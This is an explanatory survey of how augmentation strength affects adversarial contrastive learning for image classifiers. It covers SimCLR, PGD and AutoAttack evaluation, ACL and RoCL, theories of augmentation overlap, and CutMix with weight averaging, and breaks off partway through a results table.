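# Data augmentation strength in adversarial contrastive learning

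## What are contrastive learning and adversarial training, and how are they combined?

Data augmentation means randomly changing training images, by cropping, flipping or recolouring them, so that a neural network rarely sees the same picture twice. Nearly everyone who trains an image classifier uses some augmentation, but the usual amount depends on the purpose of the training. Contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images, relies on heavy augmentation, whereas adversarial training, which makes a network resist small malicious changes to its input, normally uses light augmentation. In 2020 several research groups began to combine the two, hoping to train robust networks on unlabelled data. The combination is called adversarial contrastive learning, and its users must decide how heavily to augment.

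### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation) which a simple classifier can use later. The encoder and classifier can be trained together if labels are available, but otherwise the encoder needs another task, which in contrastive learning is matching. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

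SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two augmented versions, or views, of each. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. The encoder f turns each of the 2N views into a representation, and a small second network g, the projection head, maps that representation to a vector z. For a positive pair made of views i and j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

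Here sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over every view in the batch except view i. This loss is a form of InfoNCE.

The fraction can be read as the probability that the network assigns to the other view of the same picture, out of 2N − 1 options. The loss is small when this probability is close to 1. With 512 images in a batch there are 1,023 options, so an encoder that gave every view the same vector would have a loss of log 1,023, or about 6.9. To lower the loss, training has to pull the vectors for the two views of each picture together and push them away from the rest of the batch. After training, one discards g and keeps f.

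The choice of augmentations therefore determines what the encoder learns to ignore. If one view of a dog is grey and the other has an orange tint, colour doesn't help the encoder match them. Chen and colleagues used a random resized crop (cut out a random region and enlarge it to full size), a random left-right flip, colour jitter (random shifts of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) and occasional conversion to greyscale. They added blur for large photographs but not for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes that is used in most research on adversarial contrastive learning.

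### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel value. Digital images store colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and in most CIFAR-10 experiments the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget and write it as ε = 8/255.

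That is enough to make an ordinary network misclassify images. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, with labels but no defence against attacks. It classified 92.82% of unmodified test images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Contrastive learning alone gives hardly any more protection. Their SimCLR encoder scored 91.25% on unmodified images and 0.63% on attacked ones.

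Adversarial training counters this by training on the attacks themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, x an image, y its label, δ the perturbation and L the classification loss. The constraint under the inner maximum limits the change in each pixel value to ε. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, while the defender solves the outer problem by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

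For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The sign of the gradient, sgn, gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss, η is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to its nearest edge. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack.

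Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It means little unless the attack is named, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network gives its answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of that loss can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow even though an adversarial example may be close by.

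Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not vanish when the network is overconfident. The third, FAB, is a different gradient-based attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In nearly every case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. AutoAttack and PGD are now the two common tests, with AutoAttack being stricter but slower.

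Supervised adversarial training typically uses very little augmentation. Mądry and colleagues used random crops and flips on CIFAR-10, and the crop here is a much gentler operation than the one in SimCLR. The recipe in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) is to pad the image by 4 pixels on each side and then cut out a random 32×32 window. At worst this shifts the picture by 4 pixels in each direction, which keeps about 77% of it, at its original scale. A contrastive crop may keep a tenth, a patch roughly 10 pixels wide that the software then stretches to 32. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, set the two defaults side by side. With their settings for the contrastive set, the comparison looks like this:

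| Operation | Contrastive learning | Supervised adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Random region covering 10–100% of the image, resized to 32×32 | Pad by 4 pixels, cut a random 32×32 window |
| Left-right flip | Yes | Yes |
| Colour jitter | On 80% of views; brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 40%, hue by up to a tenth of the colour wheel | None |
| Greyscale | On 20% of views | None |

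### Joining the two

In supervised adversarial training, the attacker maximises a loss that depends on labels. The contrastive loss needs no labels, so it can replace the supervised loss in the min-max problem. The attacker then searches for a perturbation that makes two views of the same image seem unrelated, and the encoder must learn to match them despite the perturbation.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, built the method that most later work takes as its baseline, ACL. For every image it draws two augmented views, x̃ᵢ and x̃ⱼ, and computes a contrastive loss on them twice, once as they are and once after an attack:

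$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{x}_j;\, \theta, \theta_{bn}) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty,\, \|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\tilde{x}_i + \delta_i,\, \tilde{x}_j + \delta_j;\, \theta, \theta_{adv})$$

The weight α is 1 by default, and five steps of PGD produce the perturbations δᵢ and δⱼ. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the clean term and pretrained on attacked pairs only, accuracy on clean images after fine-tuning was 78.68%, compared with 82.19% with both terms and 79.90% with no pretraining.

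The two extra symbols, θ_bn and θ_adv, belong to batch normalization. A batch-normalization layer rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. Clean and attacked images produce different averages and spreads, so one set of layers fits neither well. ACL therefore keeps two sets, one for each kind of input, and uses the same remaining weights θ for both. With a single set, robust accuracy under PGD after fine-tuning fell from 52.82% to 40.10%.

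Those few parameters have a surprisingly large effect. Jiang and colleagues froze a trained ACL encoder and put a linear classifier on top. With the clean normalization layers, accuracy was 91.02% on clean images and 0.20% under attack, about the same as plain SimCLR. With the adversarial layers and the same shared weights, it was 79.76% and 30.31%. A robust encoder therefore requires the adversarial layers, which ACL uses by default.

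Kim and colleagues proposed a similar method, RoCL, in the same year. Their attack also perturbs an augmented view so that the network matches it to a different image. The loss treats the attacked view as an additional positive for the clean view, alongside the second augmented view. Another term directly matches the attacked view with the second augmented view. RoCL has no separate normalization layers.

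Both methods augment images before attacking them, so the adversarial examples in training are perturbed crops, often recoloured, and almost never whole photographs. This order is practical, since *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports that augmenting after the attack largely destroys the perturbation. Both groups took their augmentations from SimCLR, and Jiang and colleagues state that they followed its settings identically. Those settings were a sensible starting point because contrastive learning needs strongly altered views to learn useful features, but Chen and colleagues had chosen them for accuracy on clean images.

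### Testing a pretrained encoder

An encoder needs a classifier on top before it can classify anything, and how one adds the classifier greatly affects the measured robustness. Three procedures are common.

Linear evaluation freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on its representations, using labelled clean images. Because the layer is not trained on adversarial examples, any robustness the classifier has comes from the encoder. A second procedure also freezes the encoder but trains the linear layer on adversarial examples, so the layer can rely more on the features that attacks disturb least. This usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. For ACL, Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD rose from 30.31% to 44.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.76% to 74.22%. For RoCL, Kim and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose from 40.27% to 47.69%. In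 *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), Fan and colleagues extended ACL into a method called AdvCL and took a small difference between the two procedures as evidence that their encoder was robust enough without adversarial training of the linear layer.

Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates the whole network with supervised adversarial training. This is reasonable if one has labels and wants the best final classifier. It is a poor way to measure what pretraining achieved, because supervised adversarial training produces most of the robustness whatever the starting point. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a network that started from random weights reached 49.36% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.97% for one pretrained with plain SimCLR, which has almost no robustness of its own,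 and 52.82% for one pretrained with ACL. Pretraining with ACL also saved time, since that network passed 47% after one epoch and the randomly initialized one needed 74 more.

Luo and colleagues tested the main methods with all three procedures on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The AdvCL row is for a version without the extra ImageNet data that the original used.

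| Pretraining | Linear head, clean images | Linear head, adversarial examples | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 |
| AdvCL | 37.46 | 37.28 | 48.58 |

The four rows of the table differ by up to 20 points with a clean linear head, but by fewer than 5 after full fine-tuning, where ACL slightly outperforms supervised training. The right-hand column alone therefore doesn't show the large differences found with a linear head.

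Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. With a clean linear head, Jiang and colleagues measured 30.31% for ACL under PGD, while Luo and colleagues measured 40.44% for the same method under a 20-step PGD, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Differences in how the head was trained or the attack was run may explain the gap, so comparisons within one table are much safer.

### The gap in 2023

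In the first column of that table, ACL scores 37.62%, 8.6 points below plain supervised adversarial training at 46.23%. The supervised baseline was strong, using settings from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a study of how much overlooked training details matter. Some deficit is expected because ACL trains without labels. But Luo and colleagues (2023) found this one puzzling because, in ordinary training without attacks, they put the deficit at less than 1 point on CIFAR-10.

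That last figure is a little generous. They cite *solo-learn*, the software library of Turrisi da Costa, Fini and colleagues (2021), whose published CIFAR-10 results cover only label-free methods and range from 88.67% to 92.94%. The library's online results (*solo learn*) include a contrastive model trained with labels, which reaches 93.82%, 0.7 points above the best label-free method there, MoCo V3, at 93.10%. For SimCLR, which ACL builds on, the gap is about 3 points in the same list, 1.6 in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, and 1.1 (94.0% against 95.1%) in those of Chen and colleagues, who used the larger ResNet-50.

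Even 3 points is far less than 8.6, so the missing labels alone do not seem to explain why ACL did so much worse under attack. Supervised and contrastive adversarial training solve the same kind of min-max problem, so Luo and colleagues reasoned that the cause was probably the contrastive objective and the heavy augmentation that comes with it. They based their method, DynACL, on this suspicion.

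## Why does contrastive learning need strong augmentation?

Contrastive learning works badly with mild augmentation, even when nobody attacks the images. So although Luo and colleagues suspected that heavy augmentation was a problem, they could not simply replace it with the mild crops and flips used in supervised adversarial training.

### The colour shortcut

Two mild crops of a photo of a red car on a wet road share most of their pixels, so they also share their colours, a lot of grey and some red. Comparing overall colours is almost enough to pick out the second crop from 1,023 candidates, so an encoder hardly needs to represent cars. This lowers the loss, but the resulting features are of little use to a classifier, because cars come in many colours and share them with other objects. Researchers call a feature like overall colour a shortcut.

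While designing SimCLR in 2020, Chen and colleagues plotted histograms of pixel values for several crops of two photos. The histograms were similar for crops of the same photo but clearly different between the two photos. The researchers then pretrained encoders on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes, using one or two kinds of augmentation at a time. In linear evaluation, random crops alone gave 33.1% accuracy and colour distortion alone gave 18.8%. Combining them gave 56.3%, the best result of any pair. The scores are low partly because the researchers altered only one of the two views, to isolate the effect of each operation. With a single augmentation, the encoder could match positive pairs almost perfectly, but its representations were poor. Adding a second augmentation made the matching harder and the representations better.

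"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" also varies the strength of the colour distortion, both for SimCLR and for an ordinary network trained with labels. Strength 1 is SimCLR's full setting. The figures are ImageNet accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

| Colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
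| 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| 1, plus blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, SimCLR gains 4.9 points and the supervised network loses 1.6. A supervised network needs the distortion less because colour alone will not predict the labels. So the two kinds of training work best at different augmentation strengths even without an attacker.

The shortcut explains why mild augmentation fails but not why strong augmentation succeeds, because an encoder could ignore colour and position and still not separate cats from trucks.

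### How overlapping views link a class

The contrastive loss pushes apart the views of any two different images, including two photos of cats, yet cats still end up near other cats. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Chaos is a Ladder* that the loss alone does not guarantee this grouping.

Wang and colleagues' counterexample assumes augmentation so weak that no two images ever produce the same view. An encoder could then scatter the images evenly and at random over the sphere of possible representations, putting all views of an image at the same point. Positive pairs would match perfectly and different images would be as spread out as they can be, so the loss would be at its minimum. But each image's neighbours would belong to random classes, so with K classes a classifier's accuracy could be little better than 1/K, or 10% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning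 invariance can't be the whole explanation. They add that some networks are invariant to shifts or rotations by design, and nobody expects such a network to recognise classes before training.

Their own explanation is that strong augmentation makes different images of a class look alike. For example, heavy crops of two different cars may both show little more than a wheel. Training pulls the representation of each crop towards those of other views of the same car. Because the two crops are nearly identical, this also brings the two cars' representations close together, without any label connecting them.

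As a toy example, suppose each image is a point on a number line. Class A has images at 0 and 1, class B has images at 4 and 5, and augmentation shifts an image by up to r in either direction.

With r = 0.3, no two images share a view. Suppose the encoder maps the four images to the corners of a square. The loss is the same however the images are assigned to the corners. But in a third of the arrangements, the two A images are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates A from B.

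With r = 1, the views of image 0 run from −1 to 1 and those of image 1 from 0 to 2, so a view at 0.5 could have come from either. If the encoder gives all views of an image the same vector, it must therefore give images 0 and 1 the same vector, and likewise images 4 and 5. The views of class A stop at 2 and those of class B start at 3, so the two classes don't have to share a vector, and the part of the loss that separates different images can push them apart.

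With r = 2, a view at 2.5 could have come from image 1 or image 4. Overlapping views now link all four images in one chain, so perfect matching would give every view the same vector, and a classifier using those vectors could do no better than chance.

Views of the two images in the same class overlap once r exceeds 0.5, half the distance between them, and the classes mix once r exceeds 1.5, half the distance from 1 to 4. If an attacker can move the views further, the upper limit on r falls below 1.5.

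For real images, the theory replaces the number line with an augmentation graph. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025), an extended version of the 2022 work, defines each unaugmented training image as a vertex. Two images x and x′ share an edge if they can produce the same view, meaning that t₁(x) = t₂(x′) for some allowed augmentations t₁ and t₂.

Their main guarantee rests on three assumptions. First, the two views in a positive pair belong to different classes with probability at most q. Second, within each class the graph is connected, so that a chain of edges leads from any image to any other. Direct edges between all of them are not necessary. Third, the encoder places the two views of a positive pair at most a distance ρ apart. Then

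$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} - \Big(2 + \frac{D\rho}{2}\Big)D\rho - 4\sqrt{q} - \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + 2D\rho + 4\sqrt{q} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here L_con is the contrastive loss and L_class is the loss of a simple classifier that compares an image's representation with the average representation of each class. Both losses use averages instead of sums in the denominator, which puts them on the same scale. M is the number of views from other images in the comparison, e is about 2.718, and D is the largest number of steps needed to get from one image to another of the same class.

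The product Dρ limits how far a class can spread, because if each step along the chain moves the representation by at most ρ, two images D steps apart differ by at most Dρ. The 2022 counterexample has no edges, so D is infinite and the upper bound gives no guarantee. If instead views match perfectly, never change class and M grows without limit, the two losses become equal, and minimising the contrastive loss is as good as training with labels.

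Real training is well short of that extreme. With ten equally common classes, L_class is 0 for an encoder that maps everything to one point and about −0.93 for one that separates the classes perfectly. If 1% of positive pairs straddle two classes, the term 4√q is already 0.4, and at a little over 5% it is as large as the gap between those two encoders. So the guarantee shows that connected classes and views that keep their class matter, but it is too loose to predict an accuracy.

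### Too little and too much

The theory predicts that accuracy rises and then falls as augmentation gets stronger. Zhang and colleagues tested this first on artificial data, with two classes of points around opposite poles of a sphere. The augmentation shifted each point randomly by up to r. Linear accuracy peaked at r = 0.5, where any two points of a class were at most two steps apart in the graph and no edge joined the two classes. With much larger shifts, the classes merged and accuracy dropped to chance level, 50%. Results from the 2022 version of the experiment followed the same pattern, with 100% accuracy at r = 0.1 and 50% at r = 1.5. The best r depends on the layout of the points, so only the rise and fall carries over to other data.

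Both versions of the work also report a test on CIFAR-10 that used random resized crops as the augmentation and varied only their size. To estimate the graph, the researchers took a sample of test images, augmented each one 20 times, and drew an edge between two images if any of their views had very similar representations.

| Share of the image in each crop | Linear accuracy | Edges in the graph |
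|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Very few, all within a class |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 12.4% within a class |

A crop of 1–3% of a 32×32 image is a patch three to five pixels wide, which could come from almost anything. With ten equally common classes, edges drawn at random would fall within a class about 10% of the time, so a rate of 12.4% means that the overlap carries almost no information about class. The first row fails because its edges, though all correct, are too few to connect the images in a class. Its 25% is still better than the counterexample's 10%, presumably because a neural network tends to give similar inputs similar representations even when training doesn't require it.

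Two crops of real photos are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so the researchers compared their representations instead. A network that already groups images by class will produce more edges within classes, which is a reason for some caution about the edge counts but not the accuracy figures.

Other measurements support this conclusion. Wang and colleagues tracked how often a view's nearest neighbour came from a different image. With very weak crops, this happened rarely at the start of training and soon stopped, so the task was easy from the start. With well-chosen crops, it was common at first and declined gradually as accuracy rose. They also varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue jitter one at a time, keeping the rest of SimCLR's augmentations. As each type of jitter increased, accuracy rose and then fell, usually peaking at a setting of 0.8, twice the brightness,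 contrast and saturation jitter that Luo and colleagues list for CIFAR-10.

The contrastive loss is a poor guide to an encoder's quality, because an encoder with a low loss can be good or bad, much as the 2022 counterexample suggests. Across many combinations of augmentations on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the final loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while linear accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

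The necessary strength also depends on the data. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of random points, the smallest shift that connects a class decreases with the number of images, because neighbours lie closer together, and increases with the number of dimensions. Images have thousands of dimensions, so they need strong augmentation. Random noise that strong would make a picture unrecognisable. Crops and colour changes can alter nearly every pixel and still leave a recognisable car, which may be why contrastive methods rely on them.

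### Replacing overlap with distance

Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object that two real photos are unlikely ever to yield exactly the same view, especially when training draws only two views at a time. The overlap theory also treats augmentation as an abstract set, so it has little to say about what a crop does differently from a colour change. Their alternative measures how close views come, without requiring them to coincide:

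$$R_{\text{class}} \le \frac{1}{1-p}\Big[R_{\text{con}} - p\,\mathbb{E}\log(C+1) + \mathbb{E}\min_{a'}\|f(a(x)) - f(a'(x'))\| + \mathbb{E}\max_{a,a'}\|f(a(x')) - f(a'(x'))\|\Big]$$

R_class and R_con are again the classification and contrastive losses, x and x′ are two images of one class, and a and a′ are augmentations. C is the number of negatives (the images that the loss pushes away) in the same class as x, and p is the probability that C is at least 1. This form assumes that the representation of an unaugmented image is the average over its views. Without that assumption, the last term is multiplied by five.

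The minimum same-class distance is the distance from a view of one image to the closest view of another image in the same class. It is small when augmentation connects the class well. The maximum same-image distance is the distance between the two least similar views of a single image, and it grows with the range of the augmentation. A low bound requires both distances to be small, but stronger augmentation lowers the first and raises the second.

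Cui and colleagues explain this by treating an image as a set of parts, such as an automobile's windshield, headlights and wheels. A small crop is more likely to contain just one part, and some crop of another automobile will show the same part, so the minimum same-class distance falls. But two small crops of the same image may show a wheel and a windshield, which have little in common, so the maximum same-image distance rises.

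Colour distortion helps most when a crop contains a single part. The wheels of two cars may differ mainly in brightness, so changing the brightness can bring them closer. In the derivation, this halves the limit on the distance between them. The halving is optimistic because the derivation picks a separate brightness factor for every pixel, whereas the augmentation it models applies one factor to a whole colour channel. If a crop contains several parts, changing the colour cannot make a windshield look like a wheel. This fits the SimCLR result that colour distortion achieves little without cropping. A drawback is that distortion also pushes apart the views of a single image.

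To test the trade-off, Cui and colleagues trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small images with 100 and 200 classes. They varied the range of crop sizes and the probability of colour jitter. As either augmentation became stronger, the minimum same-class distance fell and the maximum same-image distance rose, both in raw pixels and in the learned representations. The settings with the smallest sum of the two distances also gave the highest linear accuracy.

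Numerically, the bound is even looser than the overlap guarantee. Cui and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images. With 100 equally common classes, at least one of the other 1,023 images almost certainly shares the class of x, so the factor 1/(1 − p) is roughly 29,000. They took this part of the bound from older work and note that a better version could replace it. Support for their account comes from the experiments, in which the sum of the distances identified the best settings.

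### The best strength depends on the task

Both theories depend on labels that are not used to train the encoder, and whether an augmentation keeps an image in its class can depend on which labels are chosen. A crop that links two automobiles through their wheels can also link an automobile to a truck. That is harmless if the eventual task is to tell vehicles from animals, but not if it is to tell automobiles from trucks. Similarly, strong colour jitter is a bad idea if the task is to sort ripe fruit from unripe.

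The standard augmentations may be too strong for medical images. In *Stronger is not better*, Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025) used SimCLR to pretrain for polyp segmentation, the task of marking which pixels in an image of the bowel belong to a polyp. Their dataset, Kvasir-SEG, has 1,000 labelled images. They compared SimCLR's crops, colour distortion and blur with a basic set of resizing, rotation and horizontal flips, then trained a U-Net segmentation network. They scored the segmentations by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true polyp divided by the area covered by either, so a perfect score is 1.

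| Batch size | Starting weights | SimCLR augmentations | Basic augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Random | 0.693 | 0.726 |
| 16 | Random | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| 32 | Random | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| 64 | ImageNet | 0.819 | 0.820 |

The basic set scored higher every time, by about 3 points with the smallest batch and by a tenth of a point in the last row. Idris and colleagues suggest that augmentations have to be relevant to the dataset but need not be strong. Colour plausibly matters here, since a polyp can differ from the surrounding tissue in colour and texture, and distortion trains the encoder to ignore part of that difference. But the results come from one small dataset and have no error bars, and SimCLR normally uses batches of hundreds or thousands of images. The advantage shrank as the batches grew, and the last row also used different starting weights, so it is hard to tell whether the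 basic set would still score higher in a full-sized run.

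## Does strong augmentation harm adversarial training when labels are available?

Strong augmentation often harms adversarial training even when labels are available, so the contrastive loss can't be the only source of the problem. Changes to brightness and contrast can lower a small supervised network's robust accuracy by several points. But the harm is avoidable, and some strong augmentations improve robustness if training averages the network's weights over time or keeps separate normalization layers for strongly augmented images. Large networks tend to benefit most. Training without any augmentation also works poorly.

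### Training without augmentation

In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) used TRADES to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three levels of augmentation. TRADES is a common form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its predictions for a clean image and its attacked version differ. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Augmentation | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 22.0 |
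| Flips | 72.3 | 28.7 |
| Flips and padded crops | 74.1 | 34.4 |

Flips and shifts of at most 4 pixels therefore added 12.4 points of robust accuracy. The size of the gain may depend on the training recipe, since 34.4% is low for this network and other groups get about 50% with related methods. But the finding that these augmentations help is well supported. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, found that flips and padded crops raised robust accuracy from 43.64% to 50.00% for a ResNet-18 and from 47.98% to 55.58% for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. They measured robust accuracy with GAMA, a gradient-based attack that gave results within about half a point of AutoAttack's in their CIFAR-10 comparisons.

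Kozyra and Reinert were mainly testing a new training penalty, which discourages the network from reacting to changes that make an image more or less typical of the training data, as estimated by a separate pretrained model. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.4 points without augmentation but lowered it by 8.7 points with flips and padded crops. They suggest that the pretrained model was a poor match for the augmented images, although their experiment does not isolate this cause. If they are right, even mild augmentation can harm a method that relies on a fixed model of the data.

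Augmentation can't replace adversarial examples in training either. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten existing augmentation methods and no adversarial examples, and none reached 14% accuracy under PGD.

### Early attempts to go further

More varied images may be especially useful in adversarial training because a network can become less robust if training goes on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Robustness on the training images kept improving meanwhile, so the network was overfitting. Rice and colleagues called this robust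 overfitting.

More augmentation is a standard way to reduce overfitting, so they tried two popular methods on top of the usual flips and crops. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image, while mixup blends two images and their labels. The simplest alternative is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on a small set of held-out images. These are their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, converted from error rates to accuracy under PGD. For early stopping, the last column gives the accuracy of the selected version.

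| Method | Best point in training | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Cutout and mixup reduced overfitting, but neither did as well at the end of training as early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each, and found that weak settings failed to prevent overfitting while strong ones constrained the network so much that it fitted the data poorly. The network in the last row was trained with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier. At its best during training, it was 6.5 points better than the network with early stopping, so new images helped far more than altered copies of the old ones.

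Gowal and colleagues also concluded in 2020 that augmentation beyond padded crops did not improve robustness, according to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, a 2021 paper by Gowal and others at DeepMind. These early results were disappointing but did not suggest harm, since Rice and colleagues' network, at its best point in training, was no less robust with cutout or mixup than without.

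### Averaging the weights

The DeepMind team found that the same kinds of augmentation did help when they averaged the network's weights during training. After each step, they updated a second copy of the weights, θ′, by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

with τ = 0.999, and they used θ′ for testing. The copy is a running average over recent versions of the network. It behaves much like an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on each image. An ensemble works best when its members are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

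With padded crops alone, robust overfitting undermines averaging versions of the network, because later versions are less robust than earlier ones and make up more and more of the average. The team's best alternative was CutMix, which replaces a rectangle of one image with a piece of another and mixes the labels in proportion. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training. Three versions of the network from the same run had similar overall accuracy, but on 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two avoided.

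Without weight averaging, CutMix had no clear advantage. Under an attack that combined parts of AutoAttack with another strong method, a WideResNet-28-10 reached about 52.5% robust accuracy with CutMix and 53.7% with padded crops. Averaging raised the CutMix network by about 5 points, to 57.5%, and the padded-crop network by less than 1 point, to 54.4%. Rice and colleagues had tested augmentation without averaging, which helps explain the earlier failures.

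The benefit also depended on network size. The table lists networks from smallest to largest, with their accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10. All results use weight averaging and the same combined attack.

| Network | Clean, padded crops | Clean, CutMix | Attacked, padded crops | Attacked, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 | 80.57 | 50.52 | 52.28 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68 | 83.35 | 52.52 | 54.80 |
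| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32 | 86.09 | 54.44 | 57.50 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 85.80 | 87.80 | 55.69 | 59.25 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02 | 87.25 | 57.17 | 60.07 |

CutMix improved robustness at every network size, but it lowered clean accuracy in the two smallest networks. The wide networks, which have at least 36 million parameters, improved on both measures. Under AutoAttack, the largest network reached 60.07% accuracy, 2.87 points above the earlier DeepMind model that the team had built on. On CIFAR-100, the gain over that earlier work was 2.40 points, from 30.03% to 32.43%.

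CutMix is not a mild augmentation. Both it and cutout worked best with squares 20 pixels wide, which cover up to 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. But mixup did best when the blended image stayed close to one of the originals, and it added only 0.91 points over padded crops. The DeepMind team's explanation is that a patch leaves the fine detail of the remaining pixels intact, while blending destroys fine detail everywhere. They proposed that augmentation for robustness has to preserve such low-level features. In support, they found that inverting colours or reducing the number of colour levels harmed robustness.

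Other researchers have had less success with CutMix. When Addepalli and colleagues simply added it to their own ResNet-18 training, robust accuracy under GAMA was 41.57%, 8 points lower than with padded crops. Switching to a training recipe that reproduced the DeepMind settings raised it to 49.18%, but this score depended on small details. Replacing the network's smooth activation function, Swish, with the more common ReLU reduced it to 46.6%, and applying weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to the batch-normalization layers reduced it to 36.36%.

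Addepalli and colleagues also quote published AutoAttack results for SEAT, a method that combines versions of a network from a single training run. Adding CutMix to SEAT lowered robust accuracy from 51.3% to 49.1% for a ResNet-18 but raised it from 55.67% to 56.03% for a WideResNet-34-10. So CutMix is risky for a small network, even with a form of ensembling.

### Why strong augmentation can backfire

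Addepalli and colleagues investigated why augmentations that help ordinary training so often fail in adversarial training. Their main example was AutoAugment, a set of 25 pairs of operations that an automatic search chose for ordinary training. The operations include rotation, shearing and changes to colour, brightness and contrast. They applied AutoAugment before the usual padded crops and flips, then tested the networks on unaugmented and augmented images. The figures are accuracy under the GAMA attack.

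| Network | Training augmentation | Unaugmented test images | AutoAugment test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Padded crops and flips | 50.00 | 37.07 |
| ResNet-18 | With AutoAugment | 48.11 | 43.22 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Padded crops and flips | 55.58 | 40.83 |
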